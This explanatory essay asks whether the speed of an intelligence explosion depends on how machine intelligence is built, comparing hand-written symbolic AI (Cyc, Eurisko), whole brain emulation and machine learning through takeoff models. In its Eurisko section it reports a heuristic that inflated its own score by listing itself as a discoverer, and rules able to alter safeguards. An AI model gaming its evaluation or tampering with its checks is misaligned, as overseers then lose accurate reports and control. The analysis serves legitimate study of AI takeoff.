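# Does the speed of an intelligence explosion depend on how machine intelligence is built?

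## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which machines do the work of improving machine intelligence and progress accelerates sharply as a result. The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In the most quoted version, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

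The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that it depends mostly on the "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. But the gains may not be proportionate. If a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point and there is no explosion.

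Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more specific about pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they define the explosion as years of AI advances compressed into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set one off, though gains from the newest systems are probably getting close.

Good's argument does not depend on how people built the first machine. On an old view, though, the method matters a great deal. On this view, AI made of hand-written rules and symbols would improve in small steps, while a simulated human brain would do little until it worked and would then change everything quickly.

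### The routes

In symbolic AI, people write the system's knowledge and reasoning rules in explicit, readable form. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the explosion, begins its account of computers overtaking human abilities with a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems. The best-known theorem-proving program from that year is the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. It searched for proofs by applying rules of inference that its programmers had written, and anyone can read those rules in the program.

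Whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain. Technicians scan the brain, software turns the scan into a map of cells and connections, and a computer runs the map. Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. The copy only has to be close enough that the model behaves as the original did. The usual small example is the roundworm *C. elegans*: biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and volunteers in a project named OpenWorm have tried to build a working software worm from it. (People also use "simulation" for simulated evolution, in which programmers breed a population of programs by variation and selection.)

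In machine learning, programmers set up a network containing a great many numbers instead of writing rules. A training procedure then uses data or feedback to adjust those numbers until the network's output improves. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 are made this way. In 2010 Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the method to succeed and ruled out none of the others; since then the industry has almost entirely adopted machine learning. Good's loop has partly begun in machine learning. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

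### Three speeds

A question about how fast all this goes can be a question about three separate things.

Arrival is the period from the first systems of a given kind that do anything useful to the first at human level. Takeoff is the period from human-level machines to machines far above human level. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

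Speed can also mean how fast the world outside the laboratory changes. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a blog essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, measures this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work. On the "fast" view that Cotra describes, AI grows unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technology follows in months or less. Many sceptics expect not much more than one year of progress per calendar year. Chan and colleagues give reasons why even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much: experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators require compliance.

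A slow takeoff can follow a fast arrival. Suppose a laboratory's machine does nothing useful until March 2050, but by May it does the work of a competent engineer. Arrival has taken two months. Every further gain then takes years of experiment, and machines far above human level appear only in 2090, so takeoff has taken about 40 years.

Now suppose that useful machines appear in 2050 and take over one office task after another, until they match people at everything in January 2090. Arrival has taken forty years, but by December the machines have redesigned themselves far past human level. The office software leads to this eleven-month takeoff, even though a newspaper reader in 2050 would see it as business as usual and mistake the engineer that appeared between March and May for the explosion. Neither history determines the third speed, because factories and hospitals might need another decade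 to use the machines' knowledge.

Writers on the subject often confuse these speeds, partly because "takeoff" has no settled meaning. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, includes a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano based only on economic growth, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same catalogue classes the economist Robin Hanson's view as "slow", although he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months. He did, however, reject the idea that one project would leave all the others behind. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, well short of human level, so much of what it counts as takeoff is arrival in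 the sense above.

The speed of an intelligence explosion is separate from its smoothness, because a fast one can happen without a sudden jump and a slow one can include one. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA therefore treats speed and continuity as separate properties, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that a self-improvement loop could go fast without strictly being a discontinuity. The blog post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth". It tentatively predicts that smooth progress would reach the same end point at an earlier date, because AI that is useful early can help build more AI.

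### Bostrom's relation

For the speed of improvement itself, Bostrom proposed a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose a hundred researchers work on a machine, and each point of intelligence, on some agreed scale, takes fifty researcher-years to add. The machine gains 100/50 = 2 points a year. Adding another hundred researchers would raise that to 4 points a year, as would a discovery that halved the effort needed per point. Both together would raise it to 8.

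An explosion becomes possible when the machine contributes to its own improvement. Suppose human level is 100 points, and each point the machine has adds as much effort as one more researcher, on top of the original hundred. The table gives the yearly gain under two assumptions. The first is that a point always takes fifty researcher-years, and the second is that the work needed for each point rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence.

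| Machine's intelligence | Total effort (researchers) | Gain per year, cost of a point fixed at 50 | Gain per year, cost of a point rising with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 4 | 4 (cost 50) |
| 200 | 300 | 6 | 3 (cost 100) |
| 400 | 500 | 10 | 2.5 (cost 200) |

Growth is exponential if each further point of intelligence takes the same effort, but settles towards a steady 2 points a year if the effort rises as the machine improves. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used algebra to make this objection to Bostrom. He argued that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, because a system makes the easy discoveries first, growth ends up linear and there is no explosion. He also pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. That complaint is fair, though MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes the caution in Bostrom's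 book that the equations are "intended for illustration only".

The relation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, so it cannot settle whether takeoff will be fast. That depends on how the two terms behave. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply after "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. An ordinary useful tool is far from that point. In an example from the reading guide, if Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff unconvincing. It identifies as the most contestable step the claim that rapid progress before crossover would either be explosive already or bring crossover close.

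The route to machine intelligence can affect either recalcitrance or optimization power. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall for brain emulation once the first human-level emulation ran, because engineers could then edit software instead of relying on costly scanning and image interpretation. For AI algorithms, he thought it might be very low if a single missing insight was found when everything else was ready. The route also affects optimization power, through how many copies spare computing power can run and how good those copies are at improving their successors.

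Bostrom's relation has no separate term for the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time and argues, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that it is pivotal. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot approach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is, though it can still grow very fast.

### What it would mean for speed to depend on the route

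The claim compares two worlds with the same date, AI funding and policies, in which researchers reach human-level machines by different techniques. Speed depends on the technique if arrival or takeoff takes noticeably longer in one world than in the other.

A fair comparison of techniques has to hold other conditions fixed, including the date and the budget. Suppose that symbolic AI had reached human level in 1990 and that brain emulation reaches it in 2080. The emulations would start out with far more computers available, and if their takeoff were quicker, the later date would explain much of the difference. A crash programme with a wartime budget would likewise speed up almost any technique. Since nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, the case that speed depends on technique has to show how a particular technique changes the effort available or the resistance that effort meets.

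On the rival view, speed depends on conditions common to all routes: how much effort people put in, how many chips exist, how quickly good ideas run out, and how long experiments take. This view can accept that techniques differ, as long as the differences matter little compared with what the routes share. Some of the frictions that Chan and colleagues list as slowing an explosion lend it some support. Diminishing returns to research and tasks that resist automation would slow both emulated scientists and language models. Other frictions fit the view less well. Shortages of training data and three-month training runs are problems for machine learning in particular, and an emulation copied from a scan would not face them in the same form.

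Older technologies provide evidence for both answers. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that reviews the arguments over sudden jumps, treats gradual progress as the normal case. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows, and many separate inventions improved them over centuries. The essay finds two kinds of exception. Powered flight came abruptly mainly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Having so few people at work could produce a jump on any route. Nuclear weapons came abruptly because of the technique itself. A chain reaction does not occur at all until every part is in place, so no amount of extra funding would have produced a bomb that half worked. If one way of building intelligence resembles the bomb and another resembles the gun, the route affects at least how suddenly machine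 intelligence arrives.

How machine intelligence is built might affect when it arrives but hardly affect the speed of takeoff. In an interview that the essay quotes, Christiano said that AI safety researchers roughly agree that progress will already be very fast by the time machines reach human level, and that they mainly disagree about what happens before then.

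## Writing intelligence by hand: why progress was expected to be gradual

A symbolic system handles only the cases its rules cover, so its builders extend it a few cases at a time. The rule that reddish spots suggest measles works well in a clinic, but a medical program that follows it may also diagnose measles when someone describes a rusty car. This happened in the 1980s with a Chevrolet belonging to the computer scientist Doug Lenat. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Lenat loved telling the story because it illustrated computers' lack of common sense.

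The programmer can repair the fault with another rule, that only living things have diseases. This handles cars, tables and bridges, but a pathologist who asks what disease a dead patient had gets no answer, so the programmer writes an exception for things that used to be alive. Each repair widens the program's range a little and leaves a new boundary where it can fail. The program's ability grows with the number of good rules, which grows with the hours people spend writing them, and hardly any single rule adds much. A machine built this way should therefore approach human level slowly and visibly.

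### Forty years of Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began the largest attempt to build a mind this way. His project, Cyc, aimed to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat 1995). Staff entered each fact as a formula in a logical language, and inference programs combined the formulas to answer questions that nobody had anticipated. Given that Fred slept from noon until two, such a program can use the rule about eating to derive that he was not eating at one.

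Cyc made errors at the boundaries too. Its rules once implied that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because staff had entered that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid but had not thought to enter that a statue must keep its shape. Cyc's size also caused problems. To stop facts that hold in one setting from contradicting facts that hold in another, the staff divided the knowledge into separate contexts. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to pick the right one for a new entry. The general inference program was so slow on this much material that engineers wrote over a thousand specialised ones and eventually switched the general one off.

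By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and produced some 100,000 concepts and a million axioms, or roughly one axiom for every twelve minutes of work. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Going from one million to 30 million takes about five doublings, or one about every six years.

Lenat, the leading builder of symbolic AI, expected progress to be gradual only at first and then to accelerate suddenly. He compared the work to priming a pump. People would have to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments. In 2001 he drew a journalist a curve that rose gently from 1985 and then turned sharply upward. He kept changing his forecast of when the acceleration would come.

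| Year | Assertions in Cyc | Lenat's forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | about 1 million | 10 million by 1994 or 1995, enough to learn more easily by reading |
| 1995 | about 1 million | learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, as much as a typical person knows |
| 2015–16 | 15 million | finished, apart from specialist knowledge |

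The acceleration never came. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, and its customers put it to ordinary uses such as connecting databases and answering specialist queries. At the Cleveland Clinic it turned doctors' questions about heart surgery into database searches. Lenat said this took about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions the queries drew on were already in Cyc. This reuse is some evidence that existing content makes new work easier. So is the fall in the cost of an assertion, from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, although the later assertions may have been easier to enter, since many were business rules that a customer had already written down.

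It is hard to judge how much ability this work gave Cyc. The number of assertions is well documented, but it measures the labour that went in rather than what the system could do. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, an admirer of Lenat, described it as awesome in scope but unwieldy, and complained that it was proprietary (Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*).

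### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Robin Hanson had a more general reason to expect gradual progress, which he set out in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI. The posts are in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He argued roughly as follows.

1. A powerful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones.
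2. The small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no single team can supply them.
3. Insights leak, so rivals copy whatever works.
4. Where quality depends on many small choices and not on a few crucial ones, the best competitor is only a little ahead of the others.
5. Intelligence is like this, because most of it is content.

It follows that no single step is large, and that no project suddenly leaves the world behind.

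Hanson's main evidence for the first two premises was the case of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. If a few key insights were enough to make a team radically productive, Engelbart's team had them years before anyone else. Yet its tools never made it that productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He added that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually die out, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

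Hanson compared how large a lead the winners gained in the great transitions of the past. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival, while farming and industry gave their winners a much smaller lead. He thought this was mainly because information about farming and industry leaked more easily.

Cyc is relevant to the fifth premise. In a post titled "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found it plausible, as Lenat believed, that researchers overrate architecture, meaning a system's general design, and that somebody eventually has to supply the content. He therefore predicted that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came near its size, scope and integration. The developers of large language models instead trained their networks on ordinary text, which holds far more content than Cyc, but in a form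 that Cyc's builders had thought a machine could not use until it already had common sense.

That outcome is consistent with the premise that intelligence requires a great deal of content, since language models do depend on an enormous amount of it. But the need for so much content doesn't imply that progress must come in small steps, because people don't have to add the content piece by piece if one training method can absorb it in bulk.

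Cyc also fits poorly with the premise about leaks, because its owners kept most of it secret. For decades one company held by far the largest store of hand-written common sense but gained no visible lead from it. Hanson's conclusion holds in this case, though for a different reason, since the stock of small pieces was not worth much to anyone.

Even if every premise is true, the argument limits only the size of steps and the lead of any one group, not how fast the steps can follow each other. People took decades to accumulate thousands of small insights, and machines might produce as many in a month. Hanson could accept this, since he expects machine intelligence to bring very fast economic growth.

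Hanson estimated the pace of AI itself from an informal survey. When he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had come towards human level in the past twenty years. He reported in 2012 that a typical answer was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Extrapolating that rate over the whole distance, he put human-level AI two to four centuries away.

The sample was small and consisted of people he happened to meet. Researchers with twenty years in a subfield had probably built their careers on its established methods, which might have made it hard for them to foresee a change of method. Nobody had defined what 10% of the way to human level meant, so two researchers could give the same figure for different amounts of progress.

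The forecast began to fail almost at once. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Over the next decade similar networks displaced the established methods in vision, speech and language. Subfields that had been expected to take centuries to reach human level did so on most of their standard tests within about ten years. The respondents may still have been right that hand-built AI was advancing slowly. If so, the mistake was extending that pace to a period in which researchers switched to another technique.

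### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

Yudkowsky agreed with many of the factors Hanson listed but thought he had left out the most important, "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed that this and the compounding of early gains explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but did not improve the brains that had to design the next tools, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also improve its ability to design the next version.

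Yudkowsky had earlier compared projects like Cyc to building a calculator by entering sums one at a time. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries and still doesn't cover 1,000 + 1. Someone who understands addition can instead write a few lines of code that carry digits and handle every sum. If common sense resembles addition, Cyc took so much labour because its builders lacked the equivalent of carrying. The step from a million entries to a few lines would also be sudden, because a half-understood procedure for carrying gets almost every sum wrong. Whether intelligence has such a simple core is a separate dispute.

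The other half of his case was that people cannot edit their own brains, whereas a program is text that a program can read. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could "reprogram itself, directly, to run faster – or smarter". Yudkowsky has since repudiated parts of that essay, but the idea of direct self-editing stayed in the debate. Hand-written rules are the easiest kind of machine intelligence to read, so they should also be the easiest for a machine to rewrite. Contrary to the usual picture of symbolic AI, a symbolic system might therefore improve slowly until it could program well, and then improve quickly.

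### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

Lenat had tried this before he started Cyc. In 1976 he finished AM, a program that explored mathematics. Wolfram (2023) notes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a machine can easily generate endless true theorems, and that the open question is which ones people will find interesting. To address this, AM used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next.

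AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. The code for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in the first check makes the code pick out a new, more general concept. AM reached the natural numbers and the primes through edits like this, but then it stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The MIT researcher Ken Haase remarked that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, yet "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared" (Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*).

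Eurisko, the successor, treated heuristics as one more kind of concept, so its rules could modify other rules. For years the results were terrible, which *EURISKO* attributes to the length of the heuristics. A small edit to a two-line mathematical definition often yields another sensible definition, but the conditions and actions of a heuristic could each run to more than a page of code, and an edit to a page of code nearly always yields rubbish. Lenat split the heuristics into many small labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to three, the edits began to produce useful rules again.

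Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Over 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the opponent lost five, which left 81 against 15. Four more exchanges destroyed the rest of the opponent's fleet. Eurisko won the tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

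The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes the 1981 victory as easy and mentions that Lenat gave the program some help. Lenat said that after about every twelve hours of running time he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules of a game and few truths about naval design. For example, one rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit to the crew left 100, which was still enough.

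Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought people had perhaps already found what was worth finding in those fields.

The most telling results came when Eurisko edited its own code. It could read and change that code, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but this was not enough without some grasp of what the code was for. Eurisko discovered that one Lisp test for equality was a stricter version of another, and it replaced the looser test with the stricter one in parts of its own program. Some of these changes helped, but most were bugs, and its changes to the code that controlled its overall operation always caused bugs. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which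 almost any random change causes an error.

Eurisko also had no reliable way to judge its own changes. Lenat eventually found that one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Because the rules could alter any safeguard he wrote, he had to prevent them from changing a small part of the program.

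Eurisko eventually stalled as AM had, but at the level of finding heuristics. Lenat estimated that 100 hand-written heuristics might lead to about 1,000 discoveries, and that 100 hand-written rules for finding heuristics might lead to 1,000 heuristics and so to 10,000 discoveries. The extra level produces ten times as many discoveries, but the number is still finite, and a person has to write the next level. An intelligence explosion would require the program to keep adding new levels itself. Lenat concluded that Eurisko lacked the broad common sense people use to draw new analogies, and he started Cyc to provide it.

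Few outsiders could check any of this, because Lenat never published the source code. But his explanation of the failure has some credibility, because it contradicted his own hopes for the program.

### Symbols, or the people who write them

Cyc's progress was gradual largely because it depended on human labour. Two thousand person-years over 40 years is an average of 50 people. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power stayed low and nearly flat because Cyc contributed little to its own improvement. A machine writing one sound assertion per second would have matched Cyc's 30 million in just under a year, and a thousand such machines would have done so in about eight hours, even though the rules would be just as symbolic.

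This depends on the rules being sound. Eurisko could produce rules all night, but Lenat still had to spend the morning discarding the bad ones. If people must check every rule, producing rules faster only adds to the number waiting to be checked. If the machine does the checking, it has to recognise, for example, that a melted statue is no longer a statue, and a machine that can reliably make such judgements already has most of the common sense that the rules were meant to supply. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay, describes similar circular reasoning in stories of overnight self-improvement, many of which seem to assume superhuman ability at the start.

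Symbolic rules make a program brittle, because a rule either applies or does not, and one wrong word can ruin a page of code. This brittleness slows down an editor that works by trial and error, as Eurisko did. But readable rules help an editor that understands the code, because it can find a fault and fix it without disturbing the rest.

Foresight Institute also argues that machines would not learn to program in secret and then set off an intelligence explosion. Human programmers would get any technique for automatic programming first, and would use it to work faster. In the essay's thought experiment, 30,000 AI researchers each hand their job and salary to a machine that is their equal. If the hardware that a salary can rent improves at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend of steadily cheaper computing, and software improves about as fast, then after ten years the 30,000 machines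 do the work of about 5 billion people. That is a little more than a threefold increase each year. The essay presents this as an upper limit on plausible growth, with bottlenecks expected to keep the true figure lower. Even so, this growth is far faster than Cyc's progress, and it involves no single great insight.

The prediction about tools has held up well. Language models assisted programmers before they took over whole research tasks, though Anthropic's figures for its own research suggest that the later stage has moved quickly. These models can also write the kind of rules that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining language models with explicit rules, because the models' answers are plausible but not always correct, while explicit rules let people inspect the reasoning. In such a hybrid, symbolic knowledge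 could grow as fast as the models can write and check it, so its pace would depend on how quickly the models improve.

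## Simulating a brain: why success could come all at once

Cyc's customers could use it long before anyone thought it complete, because a program with half its rules can still answer some questions. The builders of a brain emulation might get most of the work right and still have nothing a customer would pay for.

### From tissue to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lays out a roadmap for scanning a brain, translating the scan into software and running it.

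To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres. A newer method uses an absorbent polymer to swell the tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out the fibres (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026).

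Translation begins with software that lines up the images, follows each fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where one nerve cell passes signals to another. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome, which shows which cells connect but not how they behave, such as how much input each needs before it fires. Researchers must measure such values in living brains or infer them from the structure and chemistry of the dead tissue.

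A computer then recalculates the state of every cell and synapse many times per simulated second. It also simulates a body and its surroundings to give the model sensory input and something to move.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, rather than a theory of thought. Engineers must also choose how small the parts should be, and the roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its programmers must know what each region of the brain computes. A very fine model relies on well-understood physics instead, but it needs enormous computing power. Most of the workshop's participants expected to need a level between four, which tracks the firing of cells, and six, which also tracks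 the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

All this assumes that the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so software can emulate an old games console by copying what its chips do with ones and zeros, without modelling the currents in the wires. A turbulent fluid doesn't, because small eddies keep altering large ones. If the brain also lacks such a level, emulation may be infeasible.

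### Why nine-tenths of an emulation may do no work

Hanson expects most progress in AI to be gradual, but he makes an exception for emulation. In a 2011 debate reprinted in his and Yudkowsky's book, he said that an emulation is worthless until it functions, but once it does, it works as well as a person and its owner can make many more. He compared it to a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone cracks the code and then yields one technical secret after another. Yudkowsky compared such thresholds to his telephone number, which doesn't reach him if only 90% of it is dialed correctly.

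A brain model can fail in this way because its parts constantly affect each other. Roughly a fifth of the nerve cells in the human cortex quiet the cells they connect to, and the rest excite them. Suppose the software maps every cell and connection but labels the quieting cells as exciting ones. Four-fifths of the cells and all of the wiring would be right, but each burst of activity would set off more, and the model would probably do little except have a seizure. In Cyc, by contrast, a missing rule spoiled only the answers that depended on it.

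Other errors would do less damage. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, separates the rules for how cells respond to signals within milliseconds or seconds from the rules for how synapses change over hours and days. The rules for cell responses seem robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for synaptic change seem delicate, since an antidepressant or a lost night's sleep is enough to alter mood or memory. An emulation that got the rules for synaptic change slightly wrong might therefore resemble the original person after years on some drug, coherent but with a different temperament. With no such rules, it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn anything.

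The threshold is therefore sharper for useful work than for scientific success. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success starts well below a working person, with a model that only shows the activity typical of a sleeping or waking brain. Neuroscientists would be delighted with a simulated brain that fell into deep sleep and woke up again, even if it couldn't do a person's job.

### Why the last ingredient decides the warning

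*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) points out that how much warning people get depends on which part of the technology is ready last. Suppose biologists can already scan a brain and model its cells, and lack only a large enough computer. Schons estimates that the simplest simulation of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics chips and a human one about 20,000. If the price of computing halves every two years, it would take about 20 years to fall by a factor of 1,000. A laboratory could therefore afford to simulate a mouse brain about 20 years before a human one, and people could observe working mouse emulations during that time.

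Now suppose that the computers and microscopes are ready and the only thing missing is the rule by which synapses change during learning. Without it, researchers can simulate neither a mouse brain nor a human one. When somebody finds the rule, both become possible, and the human simulation lags behind the mouse simulation by little more than the extra time needed to scan the larger brain. Sandberg warned that such a breakthrough could come after a long period in which society had seen no progress and had stopped watching the field.

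Hanson thought a delay in scanning would be less dangerous than a delay in modelling. Once a scan became cheap enough, a big consortium would form to pay for it, and it would be hard to miss. Nobody can predict in the same way when the modelling will be finished. Sandberg and Bostrom made the related point that a rich sponsor can fairly easily buy more microscopes and computers, but neuroscientific understanding responds less to funding.

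### Sandberg's model

Sandberg's paper puts numbers on this race. In a Monte Carlo model, a computer draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with its own draw of the following:

1. The level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical behaviour of cells (level five on the roadmap's scale) and typically varying by one level. This fixes the computing power required.
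2. The project's budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. The future price of computing, from an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical data, so that improvement eventually levels off.
4. The year in which serious work on brain-scale scanning begins, at some point in the 30 years after 2014.
5. The time from then until scanning succeeds, on average about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
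6. The time from the same starting point until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of thirty years.

The emulation arrives when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Suppose that in one run research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 35, and computing becomes affordable in 2050. Neuroscience is then ready last, in 2065, so the emulation arrives that year, after computers have had 15 more years to get cheaper.

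Sandberg based his main results on Koh and Magee's dataset on computing prices. In an appendix, he repeated the analysis with an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
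| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

The median moves by only five years, but the most likely last ingredient changes from computing to neuroscience. The Nordhaus data imply a lower ceiling on computing power, so in half the runs an emulation never becomes affordable. Excluding these runs may largely explain the change, because the remaining runs are mostly those that needed little computing, and in these neuroscience or scanning is more likely to cause the delay.

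For each run, Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the day the first one became possible. He chose a million because at about that price an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. When computing arrives last, a million dollars never buys more than one emulation, because the project's whole budget has only just become enough for one. If the budget was a billion dollars, for example, a million would buy a thousandth of an emulation.

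When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, the number of emulations per million dollars can be far larger. At least half of the outcomes are below a thousand, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16. These extremes occur when the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes after computing has become very cheap. Sandberg did not know how seriously to take them. With the Nordhaus data, the typical figures are about the same and the extremes are smaller.

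In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, which discusses an earlier version of the model, Hanson found it wildly implausible that computing costs would fall until about 2040 and then never again, or that the money available for such a project would never grow. The final version of the paper includes a test in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially forever. The median arrival date is then later, 2115, because a plain exponential follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. In this test, computing is usually the last ingredient to arrive, and a million dollars seldom buys many emulations.

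Almost every input is a guess, as Sandberg himself says, and he recommends taking the predictions with a great deal of salt. No body of data supports the ten years for scanning or the thirty-year spread for neuroscience. The 35% probability that neuroscience will come last therefore rests on one informed person's guesses, and using a different set of historical computer prices raises it to 51%. The link between which ingredient comes last and the number of copies is more reliable, because it depends much less on the dates he chose.

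### Reasons to expect a gradual arrival

Animals would almost certainly come first. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to record some important protein could not go back for it, and few people would risk a human brain on an untested method. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones are a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and then a human. But this sequence does not guarantee a long warning. If the last obstacle was understanding how cells work, and the team already had plenty of microscopes, the human might follow the mouse within months. In the 2026 memo, the mouse stage takes two to four months in a hurried programme with help from very advanced AI.

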